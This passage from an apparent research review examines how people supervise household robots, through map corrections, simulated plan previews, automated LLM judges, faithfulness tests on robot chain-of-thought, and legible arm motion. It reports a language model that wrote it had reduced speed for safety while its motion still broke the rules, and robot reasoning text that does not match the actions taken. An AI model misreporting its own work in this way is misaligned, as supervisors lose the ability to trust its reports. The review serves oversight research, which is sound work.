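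None of these studies measures how often people notice an error when they aren't looking for one. That rate also matters for robots that learn from their supervisors. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), learning methods can treat a lack of intervention as an endorsement. Such a method would treat the crooked wall as correct if a participant left it alone.

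### Imprecise and false corrections

People can also make the map worse. In *MRHaD*, Taki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to draw no-go zones around obstacles that were missing from a robot's map. Each person did this once with a mouse on a laptop and once with hand gestures in a headset that let them draw directly on the floor. In the harder of two layouts, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 16 trials after people used the headset, but in only 1 of 16 after they used the laptop. Participants could see the obstacles either way, but the laptop made it difficult to put them in the right place on the map.

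Software can allow for some of this imprecision. In *Human-in-the-Loop SLAM*, Nashed and Biswas (2017) treat a line that a person draws on the map as approximate and estimate which laser measurements the person most likely meant. With 16 such corrections, they repaired a map covering nearly a kilometer of indoor travel. But this only helps when the person's correction is right but imprecisely drawn. If they mistake one corridor for another, the correction will be wrong even if they mark both corridors accurately.

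None of the studies with people tested what happens when someone enters a false correction. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, did test it, but with simulated people in a text-only household. At each test point, the simulated person made either a true or a false claim about where an object was. The robot's software could accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the person. It chose by comparing expected costs. If π is the estimated probability that the claim is true, then

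- accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − π) × the cost of believing a false claim
- rejecting it has an expected cost of π × the cost of dismissing a true one.

In the main tests, either mistake carried a penalty of 6 and each action a penalty of 1. When the software gave the claim a 50% chance of being true (π = 0.5), accepting and rejecting both had an expected penalty of 3, so it was usually worth taking the one or two actions needed to look. At π = 0.95, looking wasn't worthwhile because accepting had an expected penalty of only 0.3, less than that of a single action.

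Accepting every claim would have been right half the time, because each true claim was paired with a false one. Looking every time always gave the right answer, but only because the simulator provided a complete and accurate list of what was in each place. When the software used statistics about where objects usually are, it looked less often and made 4 mistakes in 340 scenarios, then 4 in another 308. A real robot with a camera would make more mistakes, and real people's mistakes may not resemble the simulated ones.

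The same rule applies to the medicine bottle, here with invented numbers. Someone tells the robot that the bottle is empty, and the robot can't see inside. Suppose the claim is 95 percent likely to be true, throwing away a full bottle is a loss of 100 units, and keeping an empty one is a loss of 1. Accepting the correction then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 0.95 for rejecting it. If the robot has no easy way to check, it should leave the bottle alone, even though the person is probably right.

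## PerceptTwin: showing people a simulation of the plan before it runs

Checking a scene graph entry by entry is slow, and most entries have no effect on the plan. A supervisor could instead watch the plan run in a simulation and judge the result. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes software that builds such a simulation from the robot's own map, and tests whether it helps people predict which plans will fail. This test comes much closer to measuring correct rejection than asking people how well they understand the robot.

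### From a map to a simulated plan

PerceptTwin starts from a ConceptGraphs map, which holds a caption, some images and a cloud of 3D points for each object. It then gets a solid 3D model of each object, either by searching a large library for a similar one or by generating one from the robot's images with a neural network called TRELLIS. For a scene of about 30 objects, searching took around five minutes on an ordinary workstation, and generating took about an hour on a powerful graphics card. Searching is less accurate, and in one scene it replaced a minivan with a pickup truck. The user study used generated models.

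The software then scales and turns each model to fit the object's points. A language model reads the object's caption and a description of the robot, and selects the actions that apply. It might decide that the robot can pick up the mug and open the fridge. The researchers wrote the preconditions themselves, for ten actions and a robot with one arm. These are some of them:

| Action | What must be true first |
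|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Hand free, object nearby |
| Open or close an object | Hand free, object nearby |
| Put an object on something | Object in hand, surface nearby |
| Put an object in something | Object in hand, container nearby and open |
| Slice an object | Knife or similar tool in hand, object nearby |

The simulator runs the plan one action at a time and reports an error if a precondition doesn't hold. The software also compares the scene before and after and lists only what has changed, which is far easier to check than a full record of the scene. In an example from Gauthier and colleagues, the robot picks up a mug. The list shows that the robot now holds the mug, that the distance between them has dropped from 75 to 25 centimeters, and that the mug is no longer on the table. If a plan threw away the medicine, the list would show the bottle moving from the table to the bin.

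### The mug and the fridge

One task in the study was to put a mug in a closed fridge. Most people would pick up the mug, walk to the fridge and open the door with their other hand. A one-armed robot that follows the same order gets stuck:

| Step | Mug first | Door first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the mug | Go to the fridge |
| 2 | Pick up the mug | Open the fridge |
| 3 | Go to the fridge | Go to the mug |
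| 4 | Open the fridge: fails, hand not free | Pick up the mug |
| 5 | | Go to the fridge |
| 6 | | Put the mug in the fridge |

Participants knew that the robot had only one arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suspect that the words "pick up" still made them think of a person with two hands. The language models that wrote the robot's plans were also told that it had one arm, but they often broke preconditions as well when they had to put a pepper in a cooler. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human data. If so, a supervisor reading the plan is likely to overlook some of the mistakes the planner makes, and a simulator that enforces the rules is useful to both.

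### What 93 people predicted

The 93 participants predicted whether plans would succeed. They watched either a video of the map's point cloud from several angles or a video of the plan running in PerceptTwin. Each video came with an image of the scene.

Three of the five plans could not run to the end. One was the mug plan. Another had the one-armed robot pick up several blocks before putting any down, and the third had it place a traffic cone on a dumpster too high for it. The other two plans rearranged a tower of blocks and ran without errors, but only one built the right tower.

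For the plans that couldn't run, the simulation improved accuracy by up to 18 percent, a statistically significant gain. (The abstract on the project's web page, *PerceptTwin* (2026), gives 8 percent, but the conference paper gives 18 in two places.) Accuracy also rose for the two tower plans, but not significantly.

The significant gain is less impressive than it looks because the video could show the simulator's error message. A participant who read that the robot's hand was not free had little left to predict, which is why Gauthier and colleagues expected a strong effect. In practice, a supervisor would not need to catch such a fault, because the simulator has already found it and can send the plan back to the planner.

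The simulation was also compared with a weak baseline, a video of a point cloud (a rough picture made of colored dots) that didn't show the robot carrying out the plan. The simulation added clearer objects, a moving robot and error messages together, so the study doesn't show which of these helped. A written plan with a note that step 4 fails might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test that or a readable scene graph.

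Response bias could also have contributed. All three plans that couldn't run were failures, so anyone who became more inclined to answer "failure" would have scored higher on them. On the tower plans, the same inclination would have raised accuracy for the wrong tower and lowered it for the right one, leaving the average about the same. The error messages are a more likely explanation, but separate results for the successful plan would help rule out response bias.

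For supervision, the wrong tower is the most relevant of the five plans. A robot stuck at the fridge holding a mug is annoying but usually harmless, but a plan that throws away the medicine can run without an error and still have the wrong outcome. Gauthier and colleagues tested only one such plan, which isn't enough to show whether simulations help people notice wrong outcomes. The lack of a significant gain is therefore weak evidence against simulation, and the 18 percent is weak evidence that simulation would help people notice the mistake in the medicine plan.

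### What the simulation leaves out

PerceptTwin can only simulate what is in the map. If the robot has missed the glass next to the medicine bottle, the simulated arm passes through the space where the real glass stands without hitting anything.

A wrong label may be harder to notice in the video than in the graph, because TRELLIS works from the robot's images, while the language model that selects the possible actions works from the caption. If the medicine bottle is captioned "shampoo bottle", the video can still show something that looks like the medicine bottle, even though the planner treats it as shampoo. If the software searched the library by caption and put a shampoo bottle on the table, that model might look less like the real bottle but reveal the mistake.

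Some changes never appear in the video. When the simulated robot slices a pepper, the text record changes but the pepper on the screen stays whole. None of the ten actions covers spilling, so a loose cap would have no effect in either the video or the text. The preconditions for picking up an object don't include how heavy or slippery it is.

Neural networks that predict video could in principle show slips and spills without anyone writing rules for them, but they make other mistakes. *DreamTrue* (October 2026) presents a video model meant to correct one of these, and compares predicted videos for 240 robot action sequences with the results in a physics simulator. The baseline videos sometimes showed a completed task when the robot had failed to grasp the object. Their success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, and the new model reduced this to 7.1. False successes are especially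 bad for a supervisor, because the preview looks fine when they should object.

*GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts video along with each short stretch of movement. In one failed run, the video correctly showed the blocks ending up in the wrong order, so an attentive viewer could have foreseen the failure. In another, the video didn't match what happened. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), reports that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are still useful for ranking robot control programs. A ranking isn't enough for a supervisor, who has to decide about one particular plan.

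### The automated judge

PerceptTwin can also check plans without a person. After the simulated run, a language model called the judge receives the user's instruction and the list of changes. It labels the result correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. The planner uses this feedback, along with any error messages from the simulator, to write a new plan. This repeats for up to five rounds.

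Gauthier and colleagues tried this with three sizes of GPT-5 as the planner and the largest as the judge. Two of the five tasks were to build block towers. The other three were to prepare vegetables, to put a pepper in a cooler, and to prepare vegetables and then put them in the cooler. Each planner attempted each task five times.

| Planner | Success of first plan | Success after feedback |
|---|---|---|
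| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

With 25 attempts per model, GPT-5 went from 6 successes to 22. On the longest task, which took at least 17 steps, it went from zero successes in five attempts to four. These models date from August 2025, and newer ones would probably write better first plans.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the judge. Some of it came from the simulator's error messages, and some may have come from having more attempts. But the judge did catch wrong outcomes, the kind of fault for which the simulation gave people no significant benefit. For example, it detected that the pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside it. It also flagged the use of a knife within 75 centimeters of a person, and harmful plans when an instruction disguised a dangerous act as harmless fiction.

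The researchers checked the judge's final verdicts by hand and found them accurate, except in one scenario where it confused "unsafe" with "incorrect". Before the final verdicts, it twice rejected a tower for not being inside a box, though nobody had asked for that.

A judge can also work from the text of the plan alone. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 1,408 actions from household tasks that people had carried out. The models looked for unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps. On a single pass, they found 68 to 80 percent of the errors that human annotators had marked, and 85 to 100 percent of the errors they reported were real. Revising the plans over several rounds raised the best detection rate to 90 percent. Most of these errors only wasted time, so the rates may not hold for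 dangerous plans.

In one false alarm from that study, a person setting a table placed a plate, then picked up another and placed that too. The text called both plates "Plate", so a judge objected to the second pickup as a repetition. A simulator tracks the two plates separately and would list both as having moved to the table.

Other faults are in the movement itself. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) introduced automatic checks for collisions, excessive speed and places where the arm could pinch a hand. Eighteen people programmed a robot arm by instructing a language model, and all of them could replay the program in a simulation. Half could also run the checks and click a button to have the model fix any problems. On a safety and performance scale from 0 to 10, the group with the checks scored 6.8 against 5.6 on one task and 6.7 against 5.4 on another, and the difference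 on the third was not significant. The scale used the same checks, which gave that group an advantage. Still, the other group's scores suggest that people miss many such faults when they only watch a simulation, where it is hard to judge by eye whether an arm is moving at 0.9 or 1.1 meters per second.

Kim and colleagues also found that it wasn't enough to put the rules in the language model's instructions and ask it to check itself. The model would write that it had reduced the speed for safety, but the resulting movement still broke the rules.

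### SHRIMP: revising the plan and running it again

In PerceptTwin's study, people could only predict what would happen, but *SHRIMP* also let users change the plan. They typed an instruction for a two-armed robot, watched the plan in a physics simulation, and could then step through it one action at a time. They could reword the instruction, reorder the steps or change a number such as the grasp height, then rerun the simulation. The simulation can show, for example, whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin falls in or out.

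The 35 participants each tried three versions. They rated their control over the robot at 3.50 out of 5 when they could see and edit the detailed steps, compared with 3.15 when the plan was hidden. They also ran more simulations per task, an average of 7.6 instead of 4.7, but didn't complete the tasks significantly better. The full version felt more demanding than one that showed only the main steps, with a workload score of 37.9 against 29.9. This difference in workload was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three tasks, where several people found the extra detail unnecessary.

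All three versions included the simulation, so the study doesn't measure what the simulation contributed. It also counted completed tasks rather than faulty plans that people caught. Participants designed the plan themselves and knew what they wanted, whereas a supervisor approving a stream of finished plans has less reason to replay each one.

Six participants also reported that similar instructions produced different plans, because the language model wrote a new plan each time. A supervisor who rewords an instruction to make one change therefore has to check the whole plan again, including the parts they have already approved. Changing a single number in one step avoids this.

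People can also catch some faults without a simulation. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025), ten people spoke to a language model to revise a readable plan for wiping a tray. Of 24 revisions, the participants rated four as only partly what they had asked for and three as unsatisfactory. They could go back to the previous version and rephrase the request, and all ten ended up with a plan that worked. The plan was short and covered a single task, and the participants knew what to look for because they had just said what they wanted.

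### What is left for the person

Software can check preconditions, speed and collisions more reliably than a person watching a video. A language model can also recognize many wrong outcomes, at least when the instruction makes the right outcome clear. The person's main advantages are knowing what they meant and perhaps being able to see the real room.

The map may wrongly list the medicine bottle as empty when the owner knows it is full, and the judge then has no basis for rejecting a plan to throw it away. Or the map may be right, but the owner wants to keep the empty bottle because the prescription number is on the label. The judge can't take this into account unless someone provides that information. Similarly, the person who gave the instruction could have said in a few seconds whether the tower belonged in a box.

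Adding a judge could make people less careful, though. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said of the automatic fixes, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." Faults also become rarer. For example, if a planner wrote 1,000 plans, 100 of them faulty, and a judge removed 90 of the faulty plans and no good ones, the supervisor would see 910 plans, 10 of them faulty. That is one in 91 instead of one in ten. The judge would have approved all 10, so its approval wouldn't help the supervisor find them.

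None of these studies had both people and a judge check the same plans. A sensible first experiment would be to show people the list of changes, which Gauthier and colleagues gave to the judge but didn't test with participants. People can read that the bottle will go from the table to the bin in a second or two, and the owner of the medicine can see that this is wrong without a simulation.

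## Robots that write out their reasoning while acting from camera images

When a planner uses the scene graph directly, correcting a label from "bicycle" to "bag" can change what the robot fetches. A vision-language-action model has no such planner. It can show a supervisor a scene graph or a paragraph of reasoning and still choose its movements without using either. If its screen shows "next: put the medicine bottle in the cabinet", the supervisor needs to know whether that sentence affects where the arm goes.

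### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA, an open-source model from 2024, illustrates the basic cycle. A vision encoder turns the camera image into a series of vectors. A language model takes in these vectors and the text of the instruction, then produces seven action tokens instead of words. The tokens set how the gripper moves and turns and whether it opens or closes, each on a scale with 256 steps. The robot makes this small movement, the camera takes another image, and the cycle repeats a few times a second. The model learns this by copying recorded demonstrations in which people steered the robot by remote control.

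A scene graph that a separate program builds from the same camera's images plays no part in this cycle, so correcting it won't change the movement. Text can also have no effect on the movement, even when the same model writes it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, mention a driving model, OmniDrive, whose route-planning part doesn't receive the written reasoning. Other models write the text first and then use it as an input when choosing the movement, so the text can influence the choice. But the image and the instruction are also inputs, and the network may learn to rely on them and ignore the text.

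### Embodied Chain-of-Thought

The best-known early system that writes first and moves second is Embodied Chain-of-Thought. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write six things, in a fixed order, before its action tokens. For the medicine bottle, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the medicine bottle in the cabinet |
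| Plan | Go to the bottle, grasp it, move to the cabinet, release it |
| Subtask | The bottle is not grasped yet, so go to the bottle |
| Move | The bottle is to the left, so move left |
| Gripper | Position of the gripper in the image |
| Objects | Name and outline box of each object in the image |

Other software wrote the training text. An object detector drew the boxes, and simple rules turned the recorded motion into phrases such as "move left". Google's language model Gemini then wrote the plan and the reasons from the instruction, a description of the scene and the recorded movements. The reasons therefore explained movements that a person had already made.

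The text improved performance on a real robot arm. The model completed 66 percent of tasks, compared with 44 percent for OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations without the text. From an unfamiliar camera angle, they completed 64 and 30 percent, respectively. A version that wrote only about subtasks, not positions or movements, completed 48 percent from either angle.

The text could also help explain a failure. In one run, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, which it had labeled as a screwdriver in its text. The label is useful to a supervisor, but it doesn't prove that the robot reached for the hammer because of it, since one recognition error inside the network could have produced both the label and the movement. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the model could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that text and movement often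 correlate strongly.

The test of human corrections is better evidence that the text influences what the robot does. On the hardest tasks, where the robot had succeeded 32 percent of the time, an operator could interrupt each run once with a comment such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the comment, and the robot kept the new text for five steps. Success rose to 80 percent. Models without written reasoning received such comments as part of their instruction and gained less. But the operators gave only helpful comments, at moments they chose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would also have followed a false statement, or how often its ordinary text determines what it does.

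### Training on the text, then leaving it out

Writing out reasoning slows the robot down, because Embodied Chain-of-Thought produces about 350 tokens per movement instead of seven. Some of the same researchers therefore asked whether the robot needs to write anything while it acts. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same demonstrations and compared their success rates.

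| Training | Text while acting | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning first, then movements | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Both together, with text sometimes left out | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Both together | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, a model that wrote nothing while acting did as well as one that wrote everything out. Nearly all of the benefit came from training, probably because learning to describe objects and plans gave the network better internal features. On the real robot, the better of the two silent models kept 70 percent of the gain. Writing the text helped there, since a silent model more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. The silent models were about three times faster.

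Reasoning training can improve a robot's performance even if the text on its screen has little effect. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. A supervisor can learn why the robot is about to do something only if the reasoning is faithful. Chen and colleagues show examples in which the robot succeeded even though the text contained wrong or invented details. A supervisor who stopped the robot at every such error would have interrupted some successful runs.

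Leaving the text out doesn't settle the matter, though. A model that can manage without text might still follow it when it is there.

### How developers present the reasoning

Developers often offer the robot's written reasoning as a way to oversee it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one model that breaks a task, such as packing a suitcase, into steps and another that turns each step into movements. In "thinking" mode, the second model writes lines such as "pick up the purple water bottle from the table with your right hand", followed by a description of the arm movements, and adds them to its input before acting.

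According to Google DeepMind, people can read a robot's written reasoning to inspect its plans and predict its next steps, which improves trust and safety. It describes the evidence for these benefits as qualitative, but it measured performance on tasks with several steps and found that the robots made more progress with thinking on. Given the results of Chen and colleagues, this is good evidence that the reasoning helps the robots perform tasks, but not that it faithfully reflects how they choose their actions.

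Nvidia's 2026 driving model Alpamayo 1.5 writes one sentence giving a maneuver and its cause, such as slowing down for speed bumps. DeepThinkVLA, a research model for robot arms, writes a new paragraph before every ten small movements. In both models, researchers can replace the text before the model chooses its movements, so they can test directly whether the text affects what the model does.

### The editing test

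The test is to change one stated fact while keeping the image fixed, then compare the movements. A careful version, based mainly on the method of Manalu and colleagues, has six steps.

1. Save the image, the instruction, the text that the model wrote and the movement it chose.
2. Feed the same text back in unchanged. The movement should stay the same, or else the act of inserting text is disturbing the model.
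3. Change one statement that ought to matter, such as "put the bottle in the cabinet" to "put the bottle in the bin". Keep everything else the same, including the random seed.
4. Reword the original text without changing its meaning, and run the model on that too.
5. Subtract the change in movement caused by the rewording from the change caused by the edit. What remains is the effect of the meaning.
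6. Check whether the movement changed in the direction that the edit called for.

In symbols, if a is the original movement and d measures the distance between two movements, the effect of the meaning is

d(a_edited, a) − d(a_reworded, a)

For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras and measured how far the car's path moved. This is a demanding benchmark, because losing all camera images should change the path more than altering one sentence does.

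Editing the text about what the robot should do next reveals more about whether the written reasoning guides its actions than editing the description of the scene, because the image usually can't contradict an instruction. If the text falsely states that the gripper is holding the bottle and the camera shows that it isn't, a model that relies on the camera is behaving sensibly.

### What happened when researchers edited the text

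In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran DeepThinkVLA on the same 100 simulated episodes with different reasoning texts. It succeeded in 86 episodes with its own text, 89 with corrected text, 91 with the stated action reversed (for example, from "grasp" to "release"), 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant. The edits changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, but gibberish changed about as many as meaningful edits did.

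The unedited text was also a poor guide to the gripper's movements. When the text included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved as described during the next ten steps in 9 percent of cases, moved the opposite way in 15 percent and barely moved in 76 percent. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the arm might still have been on its way to the object, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

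In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in the same model. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, for example changing "stove" to "cream cheese box". Each row below covers 600 simulated runs.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
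| Objects renamed | Model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3% |

Many runs that would have failed because of a wrong instruction succeeded when the reasoning was correct, so the text clearly influenced the robot's actions. But it didn't fully determine them, since the success rate was still 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points.

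The two studies' results may differ because of their tasks. The runs in the table all used one scene that allowed ten different goals, so the robot couldn't tell from the image which goal was right. In three other groups of tasks, where the scene gave more clues to the goal, renaming the objects in the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. Karnik and colleagues could have missed an effect that small in 100 episodes. The two teams also made different kinds of edits.

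By this account, the text is most likely to affect what the robot does when the image leaves the choice open. If the instruction is "put the bottle away" and both the cabinet and the bin are in view, changing "bin" to "cabinet" in the text might well keep the robot from throwing the medicine away. Relying on such an edit would require running the test on that particular robot first.

### Text that predicts the movement without controlling it

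A supervisor can use written reasoning to predict or change what a robot does, but a model's reasoning may be useful for only one of these. Manalu and colleagues found this with AutoVLA, one of four driving models they tested. Changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path, though deleting the text had more. Yet when the unedited text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, perhaps because the text and the path both followed the navigation instruction that the model receives. Someone reading the text could often have foreseen a wrong turn but probably couldn't have prevented it by rewriting the text.

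Alpamayo 1.5 showed nearly the reverse. It responded most consistently to edits that changed the meaning of its reasoning, although the largest effect was 19 percent of the effect of blanking its cameras. But its path ended on the side its reasoning had stated in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. This measure may be too harsh, because a small swerve to the left on a road that bends right would count as a contradiction.

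Its statements about braking seem more useful. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would accelerate through a green light, overlooking a yellow arrow for its own turn. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the predicted path slowed toward a stop. They also built software that detects probable errors while the model is writing and steers it toward better wording. In 300 difficult simulated drives, this reduced the number with collisions from 46 to 32. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping from 69 to 90 percent, but its success rate stayed at about 78 percent. A supervisor reading the improved text might have trusted that robot more without good reason.

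Developers can also try to make text and movement agree more closely. *Do What You Say* (2025) keeps the written plan fixed and chooses, from several candidate movements, one whose outcome matches the plan. Foutter and colleagues instead rewarded a driving model during training when its description of the scene, its reasons and its path agreed. On German roads, which it had not seen in training, all three agreed in 61 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a model rewarded only for an accurate path. When the researchers added rare hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 images, even the improved model responded properly in both text and path only about five times. They note that a model could produce consistent text and still choose its path by some other process, so agreement alone can't replace the editing test.

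### Verify2Act: a check that people cannot read

If written reasoning is unreliable, it may be better to predict a plan's effects and have software judge them. The automated judge in PerceptTwin did this with a readable list of changes. *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) uses predictions that people cannot read. This makes it closer to most current work on world models, which relies mainly on implicit representations, according to *3D Scene Graphs*.

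A vision-language model first proposes three plans in words. A learned world model then predicts the result of each step as a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, each describing one patch of the future image. A critic network estimates whether the final grid satisfies the goal and whether each step follows plausibly from the one before. It combines the two scores, and the robot carries out the best plan that passes. If none passes, the vision-language model tries again, up to twice.

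With such a check, nobody has to write preconditions by hand, and the vectors may retain details that a list of objects would omit. In one simulated task, predicting an outcome took 0.08 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for a model that generated images. A person could have inspected those images, unlike the vectors, but on the real robot the images were often wrong, and the system that used them did no better than one with no check.

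On that robot, a small arm that moved colored blocks, Verify2Act completed 50 of 60 tasks, compared with 32 when the robot carried out the first proposal unchecked. Catching bad plans can explain at most four of the 18 additional successes, because only four of the 60 unchecked plans were wrong. The other failures without the check were slips in grasping or placing, and Verify2Act had fewer of those even though both systems used the same movement skills. In a separate test that better isolates the check, using 42 real scenes, the system ranked a correct plan first 98 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The check increased the time for each round of planning from 3.4 to 24 seconds.

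A supervisor can still read the proposed plan but not the prediction behind its score. If the critic rejects a plan, the supervisor can't tell whether it predicted a spill or misjudged the position of a block. If the critic accepts a plan, the supervisor can't check the predicted outcome for errors. The critic also judges plans only against the stated goal. If the goal is "clear the table", a plan that puts the medicine in the bin could score highly even if the critic predicts this correctly, because the table would be clear. With PerceptTwin's list, the owner could see where the medicine had gone.

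Verify2Act also carries out its best remaining plan if none has passed verification after the second retry. This never happened in the 60 runs with the full system, but when an older world model was used instead, 38 percent of the plans went ahead unverified. A supervised robot could stop at that point and ask a person, who would then have to decide from the wording of the plan and their own view of the table.

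## Legible motion and augmented-reality previews

A supervisor who can see the table can also watch the arm. After the robot picks up the medicine bottle, its hand moves toward either the cabinet or the bin, and an owner who can tell which one in time can press the stop button. The hand's route partly determines how soon the owner can tell, so engineers can program the robot to choose routes that reveal its goal early. They can also show the whole route in a headset before the arm moves.

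### Expected motion and revealing motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Roboticists have tended to assume that predictable motion is also legible.

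When only one object is on the table, a direct reach is predictable and legible. But if two objects stand side by side, a direct reach for the right-hand one looks much like a reach for its neighbor until the hand is close. A hand that first swings out to the right reveals its goal sooner, although someone who already knew the goal wouldn't expect the detour.

### How an observer infers the goal

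The mathematical model assumes that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. For each possible goal G, it computes how much effort the robot would have wasted if G were its goal:

w(G) = cost of the path so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

The probability that the observer gives to G is then proportional to

P(G) × exp(−w(G))

P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the arm moved. Because of the exponential, a wasteful path is still possible, but its probability falls quickly as the waste grows. A full calculation would include every path the hand might still take. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, approximate it by using only the most efficient one.

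For example, suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), holding the medicine bottle. The cabinet is at (−1, 3) and the bin is at (1, 3). A path's cost is its length, and the owner considers both goals equally likely. The robot is heading for the bin, either directly or through (1, 1).

| Hand is now at | Waste if the goal is the bin | Waste if the goal is the cabinet | Probability of the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
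| (0.5, 1.5), on the straight path | 0 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| (1, 1), on the detour | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

The detour wastes some effort if the goal is the bin, but it would waste far more if the goal were the cabinet. The owner is therefore more confident that the goal is the bin when the hand reaches (1, 1), although the hand has traveled slightly less far by then.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and gives more weight to early moments:

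legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. At constant speed, the straight path then scores 0.59 and the detour, which is only 8 percent longer, scores 0.64. This small difference could still matter to an owner with a stop button. If the hand moves one unit per second and the owner reacts at 70 percent confidence, they react 1.1 seconds before the bottle reaches the bin on the straight path and 1.9 seconds before on the detour.

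How much a detour helps depends on the layout. The closer together the goals are, the more the robot has to exaggerate its motion. If the true goal has others on both sides, a straight path is the most legible, because leaning either way would suggest a neighbor. Around obstacles, legibility can conflict with safety. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than people would expect. On the table, the robot might reveal its goal sooner by moving its hand closer to the glass.

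### How well viewers guessed the goal

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. They watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm heading for one of two objects close together. Some imagined the path beforehand and rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

The researchers combined the speed and correctness of these guesses into one score. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, and path type explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores.

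The results for predictability were mixed. For the dot and the human arm, people rated the direct path as closer to what they had imagined, but for HERB they did not. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, all five imagined different paths. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a problem for the model, because computing waste requires knowing what the observer would consider efficient. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of generating movements that express intent and found that which worked better depended on the arm's design and the measure of success.

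Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how far a robot should exaggerate its motion. The legibility score does not rule out absurdly wide detours, so they limited how inefficient a path could be and varied the limit. In 297 usable responses to videos of the dot, moderately exaggerated paths were clearly more legible than the direct one, and the limit explained about 20 percent of the variation. Raising the limit further did not improve legibility. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

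Too much exaggeration could lead a supervisor to stop a robot needlessly because it seems to be heading nowhere sensible. Moderate exaggeration seems to help, at least in videos with two possible goals. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan also evaluated such motion in a task that people carried out with a physical robot, and the results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and increased trust and comfort.

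### Choosing which step to say first

A similar choice arises when robots describe their plans in words. Most systems list the steps in the order the robot will carry them out, which often puts the least informative steps first. For example, "I will go to the table" fits almost any plan for the medicine bottle.

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, propose starting with the steps that best distinguish the robot's plan from the other plans a listener might have in mind. (The paper appeared in November 2025, but its newest references date from 2021, so the work is probably older.) The value of saying a step o, when the robot's plan is π, is

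log P(o | π) − log (average of P(o | plan) over the plans the listener considers possible)

A step scores highly if it belongs to the robot's plan and few others, and close to zero if every plan shares it. The software compares combinations of steps and picks the one that would most increase the listener's estimated probability of the true plan.

Ten people tested this in 12 simulated warehouse scenarios. In each, the robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, which took about nine steps on average. Participants read the plan one step at a time, and after each step they guessed which of three goals the robot had or said they didn't know. The table shows how the descriptions of one plan began, and how much of a plan people generally needed to read before about 85 percent of their guesses were right.

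| Order | First two steps | Share of plan needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most revealing first | Grab a red circle, grab a blue cube | 20% |
| Last step first | Leave by the bottom door, go to the right corridor | About half |
| Plan order | Go to the central corridor, reach the warehouse doors | Almost all |

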